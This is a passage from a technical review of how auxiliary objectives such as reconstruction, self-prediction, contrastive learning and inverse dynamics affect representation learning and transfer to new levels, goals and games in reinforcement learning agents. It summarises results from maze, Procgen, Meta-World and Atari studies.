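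The missing decoder probably explains little of this difference. DreamerPro has no decoder either, and it scored 3. Dr. G also trained on images blended with photographs drawn at random from a set of 1.8 million, which gave it practice at ignoring backgrounds. SODA, a model-free agent that trains on similar blends, scored 381. A decoder also doesn't always make an agent fragile. In the fully altered houses, DreamerV3, which has a decoder, ended up ahead of the decoder-free TD-MPC2.

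### New combinations, goals and layouts

*DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence that reconstruction can help zero-shot transfer. In one of its tasks, an agent earned points for collecting cans and balloons and lost points for collecting hats and cakes. During training, it saw balloons and cakes in both a green room and a pink room, but cans and hats only in the green room. In the test, cans and hats appeared in the pink room.

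An agent trained on reward alone might learn "can in a green room" as a single feature. DARLA tries to record the object and the room separately, which researchers call a disentangled representation. It first trains an encoder on images without reward, then freezes it and trains a policy on top. The encoder is a β-VAE, with the loss

L = reconstruction error + β·KL(q(z|o) ‖ p(z))

The second term measures how far q, the distribution of features for an image, is from a fixed standard distribution p. This penalizes the encoder for storing information about the image. When β is high, the encoder can encode only a few facts about each image, and it tends to store independent facts in separate features.

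The penalty on encoded information can also make the model leave out small objects, because encoding one takes information but reduces pixel error only slightly. In this task, the objects vanished from the reconstructions. Higgins and colleagues solved the problem by comparing the original and reconstructed images using features from another pretrained network instead of pixel by pixel.

Across this task and several with a robot arm, the median improvement in zero-shot performance was 2.7 times. Reconstruction alone doesn't explain the improvement, because encoders trained on the same images that kept the facts mixed together transferred less well. UNREAL, which has its own auxiliary objectives, did worse than plain A3C in the object-collecting task. When A3C could adjust DARLA's encoder while learning the task, instead of keeping it frozen, much of the benefit disappeared, although a DQN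 version that could also adjust the encoder did very well.

However, the encoder's pretraining images showed every type of object in each room, so the encoder had already been trained on images of a can in the pink room, while the policy had not. DARLA shows that a policy can reuse separate features in a new combination, but not that reconstruction will separate two things that always appear together.

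The evidence that reconstruction helps agents learn a new reward is weaker. Yarats and colleagues trained SAC+AE to make a simulated figure walk, then used its encoder to start new agents that had to stand or run. These learned much better than SAC agents that started from scratch. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reconstruction from that of having any trained encoder, and all three tasks use the same body. Reconstruction was also one of the objectives tested in the maze experiments on transfer to new goals, and many of those objectives gave no advantage over starting from scratch.

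Few studies have tested whether reconstruction helps when layouts change. In Jaderberg and colleagues' comparison, reconstruction lowered final scores in randomized mazes, but the agents had trained on the same kind of maze. The 2026 comparisons between world models also tested agents on the tasks they had trained on.

The pixel-area calculation suggests that reconstruction may miss a small object that later becomes the goal. If a key's colour varied in training, a perfect reconstruction would have to reproduce it, but a key that covers 16 pixels may be among the last things an imperfect reconstruction gets right.

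## Do predictive and contrastive objectives help?

Predictive and contrastive objectives train an encoder by comparing features with other features, so the network does not have to reproduce every pixel as it does with reconstruction. They have raised scores on new levels of familiar games, but the evidence that they help with new goals or tasks is much weaker. Training on randomly cropped images produces some of the benefits that researchers first attributed to these objectives.

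### How the objectives work

In self-prediction, a network learns to predict its own future features:

1. The encoder turns the observation o_t into features z_t.
2. A predictor P combines z_t with the action a_t and guesses the next features.
3. A target network, usually a slowly updated copy of the encoder, turns the next observation into features z̄_{t+1}.
4. The loss is the squared distance between the guess and these features.

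L_self = ‖P(z_t, a_t) − z̄_{t+1}‖²

The gradient updates the encoder and the predictor but not the target network. The predictor can predict further ahead by taking its own output as its next input.

A contrastive objective turns the prediction into a multiple-choice question. The network has to match its prediction to the features of the correct observation, which appear alongside those of other observations. The usual loss is InfoNCE:

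L_con = −log [ exp(s₊/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T) ]

Here s_j is the similarity between the prediction and candidate j, and s₊ is the similarity to the correct candidate. The temperature T sets how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose there are four candidates, T is 0.1, and the similarity is 0.9 for the correct candidate and 0.1 for the others. The loss is then about 0.001. If all four are equally similar, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39, the same as for a random guess.

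What the encoder learns depends on which wrong candidates it has to tell apart from the right one. If they come from other levels, the encoder may be able to find the right one from the background colour alone, without recording where the agent is. Some contrastive methods don't predict the future. CURL, for example, matches two random crops of the same image.

Inverse dynamics asks which action led from one observation to the next:

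L_inv = −log p(a_t | z_t, z_{t+1})

The loss is 0.69 if the network gives the true action a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if it gives it a probability of 0.99. The encoder may lose information about things the agent doesn't control, as in Rakelly and colleagues' fruit-catching game.

### Why features can collapse

In self-prediction, if the encoder and the predictor output zeros for every observation, the loss is 0 but the features contain no information. This is an extreme case of representational collapse, in which different observations get nearly the same features.

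A small example shows how a target network helps. Suppose each observation is a number s with mean 0 and variance 1, and its correlation with the next observation is 0.9. The encoder multiplies s by a weight w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. If the gradient can change both the prediction and its target, the average loss is

w²(p² − 1.8p + 1)

The best p is 0.9, which leaves a loss of 0.19w². Training can then lower the loss only by shrinking w, so w falls to zero.

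Now suppose a target network supplies the target, using its own weight w̄. The gradient for w becomes

2p(pw − 0.9w̄)

This is zero when p = 0.9 and w = w̄, so the encoder's weight no longer shrinks. The protection depends on the predictor staying close to its best value. It also doesn't create useful features, because an encoder that already outputs only zeros will stay that way.

InfoNCE discourages collapse more directly, because a network that gives every input the same features can only pick the correct match by chance. The reinforcement learning loss also helps, because a value function can't give two states different values if their features are the same, but its effect is weak when rewards are rare.

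### A moved goal in a small grid

Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain*, measured collapse in an 8×8 grid where the agent saw its own position from above but not the reward's location. They compared three versions of a DQN variant: one trained on reward alone, one with an extra loss that pushed the features of randomly chosen observations apart, and one with both this loss and self-prediction.

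When the agent learned from reward alone, more of the encoder's outputs were always inactive, and the features of different cells stayed more alike. All three agents learned the task when the encoder had enough outputs. With fewer outputs, self-prediction helped but pushing features apart did not, so prediction did more than prevent collapse. The benefit disappeared as the agent's moves became more random and therefore harder to predict.

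Fang and Stachenfeld also varied how far ahead the network predicted. Their predictor learned to output

z_{t+1} + κ·z_{t+2} + κ²·z_{t+3} + …

These discounted sums of future features are called successor features. The sum includes only the next step's features when κ = 0, while κ = 0.8 gives features five steps ahead 0.41 times the weight of the next step's.

After the agents had learned one goal, the researchers froze the encoder, moved the goal and continued training the value network. Agents with a larger κ learned the new goal faster. Short-range prediction preserved which cells were neighbours but captured the grid's overall shape less well. Longer-range prediction separated the far corners better, which may have made it easier to learn values for a new goal.

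In another test, the goal stayed in place but the connections between all the cells changed at random, and agents with self-prediction learned more slowly than the agent whose loss only pushed features apart. The problem was worse when the agents had taken fewer random actions in the original grid. The self-predicting agents' features reflected which cells used to lead to one another, and that information was now wrong. Moving one wall would leave most connections intact, so this test is weak evidence of how self-prediction would affect learning after a small change of layout.

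### New levels and new tasks

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested the objectives on a much larger scale. They added each one to MuZero, a model-based agent that learns to predict rewards, values and promising actions, then searches through possible futures. In Procgen, the agents trained on 500 hard levels of each game. In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the agents trained on ten tasks, then attempted others without further training.

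| Agent | Procgen, training levels | Procgen, new levels | Meta-World, training tasks | Meta-World, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 | 97.6% | 26.5% |
| With reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 | 97.8% | 25.0% |
| With a contrastive objective | 0.78 | 0.63 | 78.1% | 17.0% |
| With self-prediction | 0.79 | 0.64 | 82.5% | 17.8% |

In Procgen, the contrastive objective and self-prediction each narrowed the gap between scores on training levels and new levels from 0.22 to 0.15. The contrastive agent matched plain MuZero's final score on new levels with a third of the data.

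The averages combine different kinds of improvement and at least one decline. In Jumper, the contrastive objective raised the score on training levels from 0.75 to 0.89 and the score on new levels from 0.32 to 0.78, a clear gain in generalization. In Chaser, it raised both scores from below 0.3 to 0.89, so the agent mainly learned to play the game better. In Dodgeball, the score on new levels fell from 0.77 to 0.29.

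Neither objective solved the games that depend most on layout. In new levels of Maze and Heist, all the MuZero agents scored below zero, which is roughly the score of an agent that can't see the screen.

The objectives also didn't make up for a lack of variety in the training levels. With only ten training levels, plain MuZero scored 0.07 on new levels, the self-predicting agent 0.09 and the contrastive agent 0.13. With 100 levels, the scores were 0.29, 0.40 and 0.46. With unlimited levels, reconstruction scored highest at 0.93, followed by self-prediction at 0.83 and the contrastive objective at 0.80. These comparisons used only one or two runs per agent, so the ranking may not be reliable.

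Results differed between Procgen and Meta-World largely because the two benchmarks change different things. A new Procgen level keeps the rules of the game, so an agent can immediately use better information about where the characters and enemies are. Plain MuZero seems to have lacked some of this information. In Chaser, its features recorded the player's current position precisely, but its predictions of the position five steps ahead were imprecise.

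A new Meta-World task has a new reward function that the agent isn't given. The agent has to work out the task from its recent observations and rewards, so even an accurate model of the arm isn't enough for it to choose the right actions. Anand and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the weak transfer. MuZero's experience came mostly from behaviour suited to the training tasks, its features may have overemphasized what mattered in those tasks, and it had access to only the last 15 observations.

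The two objectives also made the agents worse at the ten training tasks, which explains part of their lower success on new ones. After further training on the new tasks, plain MuZero succeeded 94.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the contrastive agent and 51.3% for the self-predicting one. In a version with 45 training tasks, all three reached about 77%. The Meta-World results therefore show that the objectives can interfere with learning several tasks at once, but they are weaker evidence about how an agent that has learned its training tasks well handles a new goal.

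### Predicting depth and familiar places

A network can also predict facts about its surroundings that an image doesn't show directly. Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, trained agents with memory in three-dimensional mazes and gave them two extra tasks. In depth prediction, the agent estimated how far away things were on a coarse 4×16 grid. In loop-closure prediction, it judged whether it had returned to a place visited earlier in the episode.

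Agents had to find a goal, then return to it repeatedly from new starting points. In mazes where the goal never moved, agents that predicted depth matched or beat a professional game player. When the goal moved between episodes, they reached 91% of the player's score in a small maze and 59% in a large one. A simpler agent with memory reached 61% and 33%, but it also lacked some of the inputs the other agents received.

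To see whether an agent remembered the goal, we can divide the time it took to first find the goal by the average time it took to return. In the small maze, the best agent needed 14.0 seconds at first and 7.1 seconds afterwards, a ratio of about 2. In the large maze, the times were 15.4 and 15.0 seconds, so finding the goal once had hardly helped. Each maze had the same layout in training and testing.

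In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) also changed the layout, training a simplified version of the agent, with the same extra tasks, on up to 1,000 mazes and testing it on 100 new ones. The agents did not measurably use what they had learned about a new maze to return to the goal faster. Their rewards rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100 but not after that, perhaps because the agents had already learned a general way of searching.

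In two very simple mazes, each with only two routes to the goal, the agents took the shorter route 50.4% and 42.6% of the time, no better than chance. Agents trained and tested in a single maze did better. They took nearly the shortest route to a goal that never moved, and they returned faster to one that moved between episodes, though by longer routes than necessary.

Dhiman and colleagues found that predicting depth and recognizing familiar places were not enough for their agent to use a new layout. An agent can recognize a place without knowing the way from it to the goal. They didn't train an agent without these extra tasks, so their results can't show whether the tasks helped.

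### Image augmentation as a rival explanation

CURL uses contrastive learning to help agents learn from images, but it also trains its policy and value function on randomly cropped images, so cropping might explain some or all of its success. Cropping shows the network the same scene at slightly different positions in the frame, which discourages it from relying on exact pixel locations.

Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, separated the effect of auxiliary objectives from that of image augmentation. They added a wide range of objectives to SAC, including contrastive learning, self-prediction and inverse dynamics, and trained the agents on six DMC tasks. Of the 19 approaches, 11 failed to beat a SAC agent trained on cropped images with no auxiliary objective, and some did worse than SAC without any augmentation.

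RAD and DrQ, two methods that use carefully chosen augmentation and no added objective, beat every agent with a single added objective. Li and colleagues then used an automated search to look for the best mixture of objectives. The best mixture they found scored slightly higher than RAD but lower than DrQ. In one task, scores rose and then fell as the random-crop augmentation became stronger.

In seven Atari games, augmentation lowered Rainbow's overall performance, and reconstruction was the only objective that clearly improved it. On a real robot arm, however, agents failed to learn without augmentation, and plain cropping beat both CURL and the mixture found by the search.

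All these agents were tested in the environments they had trained in, so the results mainly concern how quickly they learned. The results also can't explain the gains Anand and colleagues found on new Procgen levels, because their objectives used no image augmentation.

### When a common objective does harm

How much an objective helps can depend on whether the agent receives images. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) searched a huge set of possible losses, each of which predicts some observations, actions and rewards from others. It trained an agent with each candidate loss, kept the best quarter and altered those to produce new candidates.

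The results make it possible to compare candidates that included a common objective with those that didn't. These are the differences in average score when the agents received measurements, such as joint positions and velocities, instead of images:

| Task | Predicting the next state | Predicting the reward | Inferring the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running on two legs | +94 | −33 | −109 |
| Hopping | +16 | −11 | −32 |
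| Running on four legs | −28 | −114 | −105 |

All of these results except the −28 are statistically significant. With images, inferring the action lowered the average score by 76 in the two-legged running task, raised it by 30 in a walking task and made little difference in a reaching task.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of each objective, because most candidates combined several predictions and the search favoured combinations that had already done well. The best loss for images used one observation and the three actions from that point on to predict two later observations and two rewards. This loss also worked well in tasks outside the search, but a new agent was trained on each of those tasks, so the result doesn't show that a trained agent can handle new tasks.

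Results for self-prediction remain mixed. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) used it in an algorithm that learns only from recent experience. It made little difference on average, though it mattered more when each update used less data. It was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others.

Voelcker and colleagues suspect that self-prediction helps the network retain information when the reward provides little, but interferes with learning when the reward is already informative. The loss search gives some support for this idea. With measurements as input, SAC scored only 7 out of 1,000 at making a simulated humanoid stand, and the best loss found by searching on measurement inputs raised the score to 329. On the easier task of swinging up a pole, the same loss raised the score only from 866 to 877. The large benefit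 of feature prediction in Hauri and Zenke's Crafter experiments, where many achievements are rare, is also consistent with the idea.

The explanation is still a conjecture, and it concerns learning a task in the first place, not coping with a moved goal.

### New combinations of start and goal

A study of imitation learning tests more directly whether prediction helps with unfamiliar goals. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) trained policies to copy recorded movements towards a given goal, without any reward. In the maze tasks, each recording covered at most four cells, but the tests included longer journeys, which a policy could complete only by combining parts of different recordings.

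Suppose a policy is trained on one recording that goes from A to B and another that goes from B to C, but none that goes from A to C. If the features of C resemble those of B, a policy at A with C as its goal may correctly start by moving towards B. Lawson and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to predict the features of an observation a random number of steps ahead, so that places along the same route would get similar features.

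| Objective added to imitation | Average success, eight datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Self-prediction, one step ahead | 26% |
| Contrastive | 27% |
| Self-prediction over longer distances | 35% |

Predicting one step ahead made no difference on average, but predicting further ahead helped. Fang and Stachenfeld similarly found that longer horizons worked better in their grid, although their agents learned from reward and could practise with the new goal.

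The contrastive objective may have done worse because of its wrong candidates. If A and C never appear in the same recording, the loss can only push their features apart, even though a route connects them. Self-prediction avoids this problem because it has no wrong candidates. A target network and the imitation loss keep its features from collapsing.

Most of the improvement came in tasks where the policy received measurements instead of images. In those tasks, longer-range prediction raised average success from 21% to 33%. With images, success rose only from 34% to 37% with longer-range prediction and fell to 28% with the contrastive objective. The researchers tried four weights for each objective and reported the best one for every dataset, which probably inflates the results of all the objectives relative to plain imitation. In the largest maze, no method reached the most distant goals.

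## Does a representation trained with an auxiliary objective carry over to new goals and games?

Auxiliary objectives can help an agent learn a new goal or game, but the benefit depends on the rest of the network and on how different the new task is. The most detailed evidence comes from two studies that froze trained encoders and measured how well agents then learned new tasks, one using a maze with 173 possible goals and the other using 65 Atari games.

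### One maze, 173 goals

Wang and colleagues tested frozen transfer in a 15×15 grid maze, with DQN agents that started from random cells. They froze each agent's encoder once the agent had finished 100 episodes in a row within 100 steps each. They then trained a new value network for 100,000 steps on each possible goal, including the original one.

In the first stage, each agent had either no auxiliary task or one of these eight:

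- reconstructing the image
- predicting the next features
- predicting successor features
- predicting the reward
- predicting the agent's own coordinates
- learning action values for an imagined goal in the centre of the maze
- learning action values for five imagined goals, in the centre and the four corners
- augmented temporal contrast (ATC), a contrastive objective that matches an image to the one three steps later and sometimes shifts the images slightly

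The agent used its ordinary experience to estimate what each step would have been worth if an imagined goal had been there, without ever pursuing the imagined goals.

These nine options, combined with three kinds of feature layer and a few extra settings, made 30 designs. Five training runs per design produced 150 encoders, and pairing each encoder with all 173 goals gave 25,950 pairings. These pairings are far from independent because each design had only five encoders, and a flaw in an encoder affects all 173 of its scores.

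### How similar are two goals?

Straight-line distance is a poor measure of how similar two goals in a maze are, because the path between two cells on either side of a wall can be long. The researchers instead compared the best routes to each goal. For each goal and starting cell, they computed the successor representation, which lists the discounted number of visits the agent makes to every cell when it follows the best policy. They joined the lists for each goal into one vector, then took the dot product of the vectors for two goals as the measure of similarity.

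A corridor with three cells, A, B and C, shows how this works. Let γ be 0.5. If the goal is C, an agent starting at A visits A at once, B after one step and C after two, which gives (1, 0.5, 0.25). Starting at B gives (0, 1, 0.5), and starting at C gives (0, 0, 1). If the goal is B, the three lists are (1, 0.5, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1). The similarity of the two goals is

(1 + 0.25) + 1 + 1 = 3.25

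The same calculation gives 3.56 for C compared with itself and 3 for C compared with A. The score falls as the best routes diverge.

### The activation mattered more than the auxiliary task

ReLU, the standard activation function, keeps the positive numbers a layer computes and turns negative ones into 0. Agents that reused ReLU encoders trained without an auxiliary task did worse on new tasks than agents that learned from scratch.

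The average obscures large differences between goals. Many ReLU encoders did very well on goals similar to the original, but on less similar goals they did far worse than an agent trained from scratch, and almost as badly as agents that had no encoder and fed the raw image to the value network.

Training on five imagined goals helped ReLU encoders most and raised their average above learning from scratch, but no auxiliary task made them transfer well to the less similar goals. Reconstruction and reward prediction were generally not useful with any activation. For reward prediction, this may be because this maze gives a reward only at the goal. ATC worked well, but with ReLU, randomly shifting the image without a contrastive loss worked about as well, much as Li and colleagues found for cropping.

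The alternative was the fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), which divides the range from −2 to 2 into 20 bins and gives each bin its own output. If a number is 0.5, the bin from 0.4 to 0.6 outputs 1, the bins on either side output 0.9, and the other 17 output 0. An encoder that computes 32 numbers therefore passes on 640 features, which are called sparse because most of them are zero.

Almost all the FTA encoders beat learning from scratch, with or without an auxiliary task, and they did about as well on distant goals as on near ones. ReLU encoders with 640 features still failed on the less similar goals, so the larger number of features doesn't explain FTA's advantage. One possible reason is that FTA's separate outputs let the value network change its estimate for one part of the maze without changing the rest. For example, if a feature records the agent's column, the value network can favour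 the middle columns by raising the weights of the middle bins. With ReLU, it receives a single number that rises with the column, and must learn a nonlinear function of that number to do the same.

The ranking of the auxiliary tasks also depended on the activation function. Predicting successor features was among the best options with FTA and among the worst with ReLU. The five imagined goals were the best option with ReLU but made FTA encoders worse. An auxiliary objective's effect in one network may therefore not predict its effect in another.

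The ranking may also depend on the weight λ given to each objective, which was 1 for successor features but only 0.0001 for reconstruction. The researchers tuned only the step size, so reconstruction might have done better with another weight.

Transfer also depended on the new value network. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a linear function, which can only add up weighted features, no encoder beat learning from scratch. So even the encoders that had transferred did not make the new task simple enough for a linear function.

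### What the best encoders had in common

To see why some encoders transferred better, the researchers measured six properties of each one. The most informative was complexity reduction, which depends on how sharply values change between observations with similar features. For a pair of observations i and j, the ratio is

|V(i) − V(j)| / ‖φ(i) − φ(j)‖

where V is the value and φ the features. A low average over many pairs means that the encoder has done most of the work, so the value network can be a simple function.

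Diversity measures whether an encoder separates observations that have similar values. Two cells on opposite sides of the goal, each five steps away, have the same value. An encoder could give them nearly the same features without making the value estimates worse. But if the goal moves next to one of the cells, the new value network needs to tell them apart.

Dynamics awareness measures how much more similar the features of consecutive observations are than those of random pairs. If the features of consecutive observations are 1 unit apart on average and those of random pairs are 4 units apart, dynamics awareness is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. The remaining properties are sparsity, orthogonality (how little the features of different observations overlap) and non-interference (how little an update for some observations worsens the estimates for others).

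The encoders that transferred best had high complexity reduction, medium to high dynamics awareness, and medium orthogonality and sparsity. None of them had an extreme value for any property.

These are correlations, and part of the pattern reflects the difference between the two activations. Every FTA encoder had higher complexity reduction and diversity than any ReLU encoder, but among the FTA encoders, the best had relatively low values of both. Sparsity doesn't explain FTA's advantage either, since the sparsest encoders used ReLU, and their sparsity had no clear relation to how well they transferred.

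A test on Atari supported some of these findings. The researchers trained Rainbow on the default modes of Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout for 200 million frames, froze its convolutional layers, and trained the rest of the network for 10 million frames in other modes. The frozen layers helped even in Freeway modes with trucks and heavier traffic, while frozen random layers generally prevented learning. Training had again greatly increased complexity reduction, but dynamics awareness had fallen in Space Invaders and Breakout, so an encoder can transfer without much dynamics awareness.

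### From 50 games to 15 new ones

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested larger changes than a switch to another mode of the same game. They trained the same large image network, ResNet-50, with a different objective each time, on 10 million recorded steps from 50 Atari games. The recordings came from DQN agents at various stages of learning, so they included both good and bad play.

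They then froze the encoder and trained new layers on top of it for each test game. The test games were the original 50 games, 10 new games of familiar types such as shooting, and 5 very different games, including a maths quiz and Othello. The new layers learned either by imitating 50,000 frames of expert play or by reinforcement learning over 50,000 steps.

In the table, a score of 0 matches random play. A score of 1 matches a fully trained DQN agent in the first two groups of games and a Rainbow agent trained for 2 million steps in the third. Scores are comparable only within a column.

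| What the encoder learned to do | Imitation, same games | Imitation, related | Imitation, very different | RL, same games | RL, related | RL, very different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Fill in hidden parts of an image (MAE) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Match altered copies of an image (CURL) | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
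| Match an image to a later one (ATC) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Fill in a later image (SiamMAE) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Tell the near future from the far future (R3M) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Copy the recorded actions | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Predict future features | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Infer the action | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
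| Predict actions that lead to a given return | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Estimate action values (CQL-M) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Estimate the distribution of returns (CQL-D) | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that objectives using only images or video help on all kinds of games, while those fitted to actions or rewards help mainly on games similar to the training games. The imitation results broadly fit this conclusion, since the three objectives that use rewards do best on the training games and those that use video do well on very different games.

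The pattern has exceptions. On the very different games, the objective of inferring the action, which requires recorded actions, did about as well as ATC under imitation and best of all under reinforcement learning. On related games, CQL-M did best under reinforcement learning. The objectives that use rewards never did worse than a random encoder. Their advantage shrank as the games became less familiar, but they still beat both image objectives on the very different games under imitation.

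The averages for the very different games also rest on little evidence. They are interquartile means, which drop the top and bottom quarters of the scores. Most Othello and Klax scores fall in those quarters, because nearly every encoder beat the reference agent in Othello and scored close to random play in Klax. That leaves about three games. ATC's lead over CQL-D comes from Human Cannonball, where ATC scored 2.8 and CQL-D scored 1.3. CQL-D did better in the maths quiz, scoring 3.3 to ATC's 2.9.

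A frozen random encoder is also an easy baseline to beat. In imitation tests with a smaller network, ResNet-18, training everything from scratch scored 0.25 on the original games, while the best frozen encoder scored 0.18. The two scored about the same on related games. Encoders trained on video slightly outperformed training from scratch with ResNet-50.

Using only recordings of the DQN agents' later, more skilful play raised CQL-D's score on the original games from 0.32 to 0.34 but lowered it on the very different ones from 0.49 to 0.38. Skilled play tends to be repetitive, so the encoder has fewer situations to learn from. MAE and SiamMAE, which fill in missing image content, did worse than comparable objectives in games with tiny objects, as expected from the argument about pixel area.

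Neither study measures zero-shot robustness, because the researchers trained new layers for every goal and game. Without that training, an agent with the same encoder could still walk to the old goal.

### Does training on rewards help or hurt?

The two studies' results seem to conflict on reward-based objectives. Learning values for five imagined goals was the best auxiliary task for ReLU encoders in the maze, but objectives fitted to rewards lost much of their advantage in Atari when the games changed.

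Transfer probably depended on how well the training rewards covered the later tasks. The researchers chose the five imagined goals because they resembled those tasks. The goals were spread across the maze, so an encoder had to keep position information that was also useful for the goals in between. The 50 Atari games supplied more rewards, but, as in the blue-key problem, those rewards didn't require the encoder to keep the information needed later, in this case for a maths quiz.

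Successor features show the same dependence in a form that is easy to calculate. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = φ·w, the action value is the same weighted sum of the successor features ψ:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

When the goal moves, the agent can keep ψ and learn only new weights w. But ψ also depends on the policy. In the three-cell corridor, suppose the agent has learned ψ for a policy that always moves right, and the goal moves to A. At B, the agent can tell that stepping left earns a reward because it reaches A. At C, stepping left and then following the old policy leads back to C, so the estimated value is 0 for both moves. If the agent also has successor features for a policy that moves left, they give a positive value at C, and the agent can head for A.

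*Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this effect in a small grid with four end points. The experiments used successor features learned under randomly drawn rewards. The resulting policy for new rewards was better when the earlier draws covered the range of possible rewards more fully.

This limit applied less directly in the maze study, because successor features only shaped the encoder and the new value network could learn any policy. The features still reflected the routes to a single goal, however. An earlier method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments* (Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues, 2016) handled changes of policy by continuing to train both the features and the successor features on each new task. It combined them with reconstruction and reward prediction, and a robot that had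 learned one maze task needed much less training for the next.

Fitting the original rewards may even help when the changes are small. Kim and colleagues also tested their encoders on altered modes of 21 of the original games. The encoders trained with rewards did best there, as they had in the unaltered games, presumably because players earned points in almost the same way.

### Newer tests of reuse

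Recent work confirms that agents can reuse frozen encoders, but it offers less evidence about which objective makes this possible. *RAIL* (2026) trains a "teacher" policy whose features a "student" with different observations can reproduce. In three environments, *RAIL* froze the encoders after one task and trained a new policy on top of them for a second task, using the teacher's observations. With no training of its own on the second task, the student did almost as well as when the whole system was trained on that task from the start.

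In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new policy trained with both contrastive encoders frozen reached 23.0% success in a large maze with a simulated four-legged robot, compared with 22.3% when only the goal encoder was frozen. Freezing both did not visibly reduce success, but this was a single run in the same maze where the encoders had been trained.

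*Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (2026) reports a partial counterexample to the failure of linear value functions. Agents with a linear value function and a hierarchical successor representation needed significantly fewer episodes to adapt to a new goal. The agents had no deep encoder, so the result shows that successor representations can make a new goal easier to learn, but not that a deep network will learn suitable representations from images.

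Pre-training may neglect small objects. In *From Pixels to Temporal Correlations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that reconstruction and one-step prediction favour large, still parts of a video. Their method picks a random time span and trains the encoder to give frames within that span more similar representations than frames further apart. Short spans emphasize fast changes and long spans emphasize slow ones, whatever the size of the object. After pre-training on internet videos, agents learned faster and reached higher scores in control, robot-arm and driving tasks. Training continued to adjust the network on each task, so these results are evidence about fine-tuning.

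An encoder pre-trained on ordinary photographs can also fail to pick out what matters in a game. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) reports that in Atari's Boxing, an encoder that started from random weights adapted better than ones pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The suggested reason is that classifying photographs trains a network to look for one main item, so the agent tends to overlook its opponent.

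*Play to Generalize* (2025) tested a language model that also accepts images on new games without further training, but it used no auxiliary objective. The model was trained with reinforcement learning on two simple games, Snake and a rotation puzzle, and its total reward then rose on seven Atari games it had not trained on. It had already learned from a vast amount of text and images, so reinforcement learning could build on knowledge that the encoders in the maze never had.
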